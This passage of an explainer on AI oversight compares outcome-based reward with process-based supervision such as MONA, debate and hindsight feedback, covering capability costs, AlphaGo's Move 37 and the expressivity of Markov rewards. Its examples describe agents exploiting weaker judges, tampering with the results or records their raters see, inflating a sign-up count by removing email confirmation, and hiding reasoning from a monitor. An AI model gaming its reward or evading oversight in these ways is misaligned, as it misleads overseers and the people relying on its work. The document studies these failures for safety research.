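Both studies used finished models and did not train them to win. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI as the judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's ratings. Debate therefore seems better than a lone judge, but it does not yet seem reliable enough that it would rarely approve something seriously harmful.

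### Letting the rater see what happens

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite remedy, hindsight feedback, which spares raters the forecasting instead of making them better at it. Suppose a chatbot assures a shopper that a router will cover the whole house. The confident answer may please a rater who judges it immediately, but it won't please one who first sees the simulated shopper get no signal upstairs.

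Hindsight feedback would help the internet provider in the same way. An overseer who watched a simulated month would see that hardly anyone reads the booklet and that the router restarts work, even though nobody knows why. This deals directly with the particle accelerator dilemma, because the overseer no longer has to follow the argument. It would also expose the address check, but only if the simulation shows more than the number of complaints.

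Multi-step reward hacks also return when the overseer rates an action after seeing its results. If the overseer checks the camera's view of the desk before rating the corridor robot's trip to fetch the photograph, they see what looks like a delivered cup and approve the trip. A hack returned for a similar reason when the frozen model judged loan summaries by the decision it would make from them.

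The danger is smaller if the agent can't influence what the rater sees. A chatbot can't change whether a router's signal reaches the upstairs rooms, so it is sensible to rate that kind of advice in hindsight. But an agent that works for weeks on a company's systems can often change both the results and the records of them.

To prevent this, Park and Choi kept the agent and the simulator on separate networks and checked before each run that the agent couldn't reach the simulator. In a third version of their experiment, the website kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose, so no accepted change could lower the count. This version finished with an average of 113 sign-ups, compared with 87 under the stronger judge and 77 under the agent's own verdict.

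At one point the agent removed the step where new users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, so a rule based on the count would keep the change. The judge that read the files had rejected it on the grounds that it would only add unverified sign-ups. Isolating the simulator stopped the agent from tampering with the count, but the count still didn't measure whether the new users were real.

A company could require both the judge's approval and a rise in sign-ups before it keeps a change. That would have blocked both the testimonial and the missing confirmation step, but also the good changes that the judge wrongly rejected. Requiring both is probably better than either test alone for checking a finished agent, though an agent trained on the combined test could learn to pass both parts.

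## Less capability, or a different goal?

The last premise of the safety argument is that the safety gained by rewarding approved means is worth the ability lost. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much ability is lost. Of the internet provider's four plans, outcome reward favours the broken complaints form and advance approval favours the booklet. Measured by the complaint count, approval leaves the company 12 − 3 = 9 points worse off. Measured by what the two plans are really worth, approval leaves it 2 − (−20) = 22 points better off. Compared with the best plan available, the router restarts, the booklet is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points less.

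### What happens to Move 37

The usual example of lost ability is AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent to learn under MONA. Steven Byrnes uses the same example in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, quoting expert players who said that if they had played AlphaGo's moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists".

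Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and follows computer Go, doubts that Move 37 is the best example. In the match footage, Lee Sedol returns to the table after AlphaGo has played the move, and he thinks hard about his reply rather than treating the move as a blunder. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp its point fairly soon. Filan thinks a good amateur would have rated the move low, while a top professional of the time might have rated it high.

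Even a high rating might not have been enough, because training on approval reinforces whichever action gets the highest rating. The professional would have had to prefer Move 37 to every familiar move. According to Filan, the experts didn't think it was a blunder, but they didn't see why it was the best move either. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, suggested that a team of experts might have come to favor the move if they had debated it at length.

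Filan finds better examples in Go openings, where programs overturned much of what players believed. Some of the programs' opening moves look bad until someone plays out the next ten moves and finds that the natural replies fail. An overseer who looked only ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200, could therefore approve of many moves that seem wrong at first.

Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program on approval from a weaker program that plays like a good amateur, then seeing how far the new program surpasses the weaker one. Lindner liked the proposal. He expects that the program would miss some exceptionally good moves but could still become far better than any human, because people are much better at judging moves than at inventing them. This is a plausible guess for Go.

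### Novel excellence and evidence of safety

Farquhar and colleagues describe choosing a training method as choosing a point on a *Pareto frontier*, a curve along which getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. The two good things here are an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions will have good consequences.

The argument refers to evidence of safety rather than safety itself, and the distinction matters. A developer who rewards approved means gives up some capability even when, as with AlphaGo's Move 37, nothing would have gone wrong without approval.

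A developer can move along the frontier by changing how many steps ahead training looks, or how closely the overseer's approval tracks simulated results. The developer may also be able to get more excellence without weakening the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues point out in their forum post about MONA that an agent could think of a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. It could also work at a speed and scale that people can't match. For example, the provider's agent could phone every customer whose connection slowed overnight. Any overseer would see why that was useful, but the staff could never do it.

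Lindner thinks the method could produce systems good enough to provide many of the benefits of superhuman AI, such as automating AI safety research, without many of the risks. He doesn't expect it to match outcome training when the outcome reward is well specified.

### A cost that might be infinite

Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability. For the advanced systems where safety matters most, he thinks the loss is "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. His main reason is that an auditor lacks the context an agent has built up during a project. If he did a project while caring only about how his next step would look to his boss, he would expect it to go much worse than if the boss had done it herself.

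The proof that a MONA agent does at least as well as its overseer doesn't rule this out, because it assumes perfect ratings, and Byrnes doubts that an auditor without the context could give them. Lindner's experience suggests otherwise. He often reads a student's research proposal and recognises a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself.

Both views could be right, because they concern different steps. A research proposal usually comes at the start of a project and includes its own explanation. Byrnes's example of an email asking a bolt supplier about its steel comes in the middle of designing an aeroplane. Relying on approval probably reduces capability only slightly for steps that a newcomer can judge, and it probably reduces capability more as the agent learns things during the project that its overseer doesn't know.

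Byrnes's estimate also depends on his assumption that advanced AI systems will use *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning*, which he puts in the same broad category as the learning a human brain does over a lifetime. Such a system learns how the world works, uses that knowledge to plan, and has a separate part that learns to judge how promising each plan is. It would work out much of what it knows on its own, in a form that nobody can easily read.

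Byrnes warns that his conclusions might not apply to language models. A language model starts by imitating human text and does much of its reasoning in words, so an auditor can read at least some of the context that he thinks would be missing. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of capability is infinite for such models, but a weaker reason to think it is small, since written reasoning can leave out what matters.

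In 2023, Byrnes thought that rewarding approved means might not reduce the capability of that year's AI systems, and might even increase it, because they were poor at figuring things out and learning from their mistakes. By 2026, researchers were giving agents software projects that would take an expert 40 hours or more, so his guess is weak evidence about the strongest systems now. He also worried that there were good answers to his objections that he hadn't looked hard enough to find. His argument is a reason to expect a greater loss of capability as the work gets longer and harder to follow, but without experiments on long projects, we don't know how much greater the loss will be.

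### Paying the cost alone

Byrnes compares two teams to explain the capability lost by supervising the process. Team A's chief executive insists on this supervision, while Team B's chief executive lets the staff do whatever makes the AI most powerful. The loss is the difference in power between the two AIs. If it is large, Team A may not be able to keep its policy for long.

Suppose a company earns 10 from an agent trained on outcomes and 6 from an agent trained on approval. Outcome training carries a probability $p$ of an accident that does 1,000 in damage, of which the company itself bears 5%, and approval avoids the accident. The company does better for itself with outcome training if

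$$10 - 50p > 6, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < 8\%$$

But society as a whole does better with approval if

$$6 > 10 - 1000p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > 0.4\%$$

If the risk is between 0.4% and 8%, a self-interested company chooses the method that is worse for society as a whole. Competition adds to the problem. If a rival with a more powerful agent takes the careful company's customers, the 6 shrinks, and the rival's agent may still cause an accident.

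A developer may feel this pressure even if using approval does not reduce true value. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA will often produce an agent that looks worse, because ordinary training optimises the same score that people use to compare agents. The provider's managers would see a score of 3 from one agent and 12 from the other, and might not learn about the broken form until much later.

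A reader of their post asked why companies hadn't already adopted the method if it worked. One of the researchers wouldn't speculate about companies in public, but he thought he could probably suggest improvements to any AI developer. That is a fair answer, since companies often overlook useful methods. Still, the lack of adoption is some evidence that the method wasn't worth using at the time, as the researchers themselves believed.

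Sebastian Farquhar hopes that a coalition will form behind a "satisficing design", which aims for good enough results instead of the best possible ones. He thinks people might support it if they were confident they would still get the benefits they want from AI, though he calls this a gamble. Ought suggests that laws could help, perhaps ones similar to existing rules on algorithmic transparency. It also expects the pressure to train on outcomes to ease as people get better at building process-based systems. Improving these systems is probably the most dependable remedy, because it reduces what companies give up by not training on outcomes, instead of asking them to accept the loss.

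### When approval costs nothing

Ought's argument implies that supervising the process doesn't reduce capability on tasks such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over 30 years, because nobody has outcomes to train on. This holds if the only alternative is no training. But a developer can often train an agent on a similar task that does have outcomes, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could train on questions that will be answered within a year, and then make 30-year forecasts. If that worked better than following approved steps, supervising the process would reduce capability even here, although it would take decades to find out.

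When the outcome measure is faulty, rewarding approved means can improve performance, as it did in both of MONA's experiments with language models. Lindner told AXRP that safety and performance trade off there only if performance is measured by the faulty reward. He thinks approval could plausibly help in practice too. For instance, a coding agent trained on speed and test results might learn to leave out error checks that no test requires. Approval from a reviewer who expected those checks would reward the agent for keeping them.

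A developer needs a better measure than the one used in training to notice such a gain. Training on that better measure instead will sometimes be the right choice, but a careful evaluation may take too many resources to repeat for every training attempt. An agent trained on it might also learn to exploit any flaws it has. The experiments are good evidence that approval can bring a real gain, but not that such gains are common.

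### Approval as a substitute

Whether lower performance is a drawback also depends on why someone wants to reward approved means. The simplest reason is that they care about results but don't trust any measure of them, so they use approval as a substitute.

One way to check whether this is someone's reason is to imagine a perfect outcome measure, which would rank the results of every plan as people would if they knew everything about those results, including side effects and events far in the future. Anyone who wants approval only as a substitute for such a measure would stop using approval once the measure existed, except perhaps to speed up learning. The provider's agent would then restart the routers.

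On this reading, "cost" is the right word for the 8 points the company loses by using approval instead of a perfect measure. But the company doesn't have a perfect measure. It has the complaint count, and using approval instead of that avoids a disaster.

### Means that people want for their own sake

People can also care how an agent gets a result, whatever the result is. A lender may refuse to consider nationality even if it predicts perfectly who will repay. In DeepMind's loan task, an agent could earn an average reward of 1 per decision by using nationality and at most 0.4 without it. A lender who objects to using nationality hasn't lost 0.6, because the lender never wanted to make decisions that way, and the lower score doesn't show that the agent is less capable.

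This lender wouldn't change its mind even if it could measure repayment perfectly. The internet provider might likewise refuse to let its agent read private messages, even if reading them helped with repairs and no customer found out. In cases like these, using approved means is part of the goal, so calling the lower score a loss of capability is misleading.

But this doesn't justify every loss. The provider's overseer didn't object to restarting routers and would have been glad to learn that it helped. Advance approval keeps an agent from acts that people object to and from acts they don't understand. Only the second kind of exclusion is a drawback, and a developer can't tell from the final score how much of the shortfall comes from each.

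### Restrictions as part of what to achieve

Defenders of Sutton and Barto's maxim could reply that it already allows for the lender's rule. Under the maxim, designers should reward what they want an agent to achieve, and a lender can want fair lending just as the designer of a robot arm can want smooth motion. The lender can include the restriction in the reward and leave the agent to find the best way to lend within it.

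This works only if a reward can express the restriction. Many researchers assume it can, because they accept the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this for the standard kind of reward, called a *Markov reward*, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything that happened earlier.

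"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" treats a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that, for some tasks, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. In one such task, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

The lender's rule can have the same problem. Take two applications that are identical except that one applicant is Welsh and the other English. The lender is happy to accept both or reject both, but not to treat them differently. Let $a_W$ and $r_W$ be the rewards for accepting and rejecting the Welsh applicant, and $a_E$ and $r_E$ the rewards for the English one. Then

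$$(a_W + a_E) + (r_W + r_E) = (a_W + r_E) + (r_W + a_E)$$

The left side adds up the totals for the two fair policies, and the right side does the same for the two unfair ones. If both fair policies earned more than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger, but the sides are equal because they contain the same four numbers. No set of rewards for separate decisions can capture this rule, because whether accepting one applicant is fair depends on what happened to the other.

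A stricter rule avoids the difficulty. If the lender wants the agent to accept everyone with a positive cash flow and nobody else, it can reward those decisions. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways, and chose two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the algorithm's reward quickly learned to follow one of them. The usual reward, which gives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. An agent can therefore learn careful conduct from a reward, as well as how to get results, at least in a world this small.

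Abel and colleagues tested how often rewards fail by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no Markov reward could express. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But designers don't choose their goals at random, so these results don't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

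The lender could also get around this by including the decision on the first application in the description of the second, and rewarding the agent when the two decisions match. Or it could use more than one score. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a reward made up of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The lender could keep one score for Welsh acceptances minus English ones and another for the reverse, and require that neither is negative.

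More expressive formal languages can help too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't produce. Reward machines, which track what has happened so far, can produce it, and so can linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. But in a deterministic environment, linear temporal logic can only sort deterministic policies into two groups, so it can't rank three of them.

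An overseer who remembers earlier decisions could also enforce the lender's rule, by disapproving when the English applicant gets a different answer from the Welsh one. An outcome reward that compares all the decisions at the end of the day could enforce it too. The theorem is a serious objection to the idea that a reward without memory can express any goal, but it gives no special support to advance approval.

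Abel and colleagues give another example that is harder to get around, in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a situation that never arises. The policies always earn the same return, so no reward can favour one over the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as equally good because they lead to the same outcomes.

A lender might disagree and care about how the agent decides, even when its record of decisions is spotless. DeepMind's researchers changed the nationality on an application to find out what the agent would have done for an applicant who didn't exist, and that depends on how it decides. In practice, the lender can get around this too by training the agent on invented applications that cover the missing situations.

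### If the measure were perfect

Christiano, Ought and the MONA researchers give different reasons for rewarding means, but with a perfect outcome measure, most of those reasons would disappear.

In his 2014 essay, Christiano treats it as a limitation of approval that a chess-playing agent would make the moves its overseer likes instead of the best ones. He also tells the overseer to give higher ratings to actions with better consequences, so approval serves as a substitute for outcomes.

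His point about leaving decisions open is also a reason to want a substitute. People may value being able to change their minds, but a perfect measure would already account for whatever they came to want later. Keeping decisions open is valuable because people can't be sure that a measure is perfect.

Ought's two main reasons for supervising the process are that outcomes may be unavailable and that measures of them can be gamed. A perfect measure that was always available would remove both reasons. Training all the parts of a system together would then raise scores with no drawback.

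Ought's concern about models that develop aims of their own would remain even if the measure were perfect, because a model could score perfectly throughout training and still pursue something else afterwards. That is a reason to build systems from parts people understand. But the concern is still about results, and Ought doesn't argue that understandable parts are valuable in themselves.

Farquhar and colleagues are the most explicit, writing that MONA is for settings where developers don't trust their reward function. Their loan task is the clearest case of a restriction that someone might want for its own sake. But they use it to study agents that hide their reasoning from a monitor, and they don't argue that fair procedures matter regardless of results.

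They would all like the provider's agent to restart the routers, and they accept that an agent trained on approval may never learn to do it. So none of them can answer the objection about lost capability by saying that they have a different goal.
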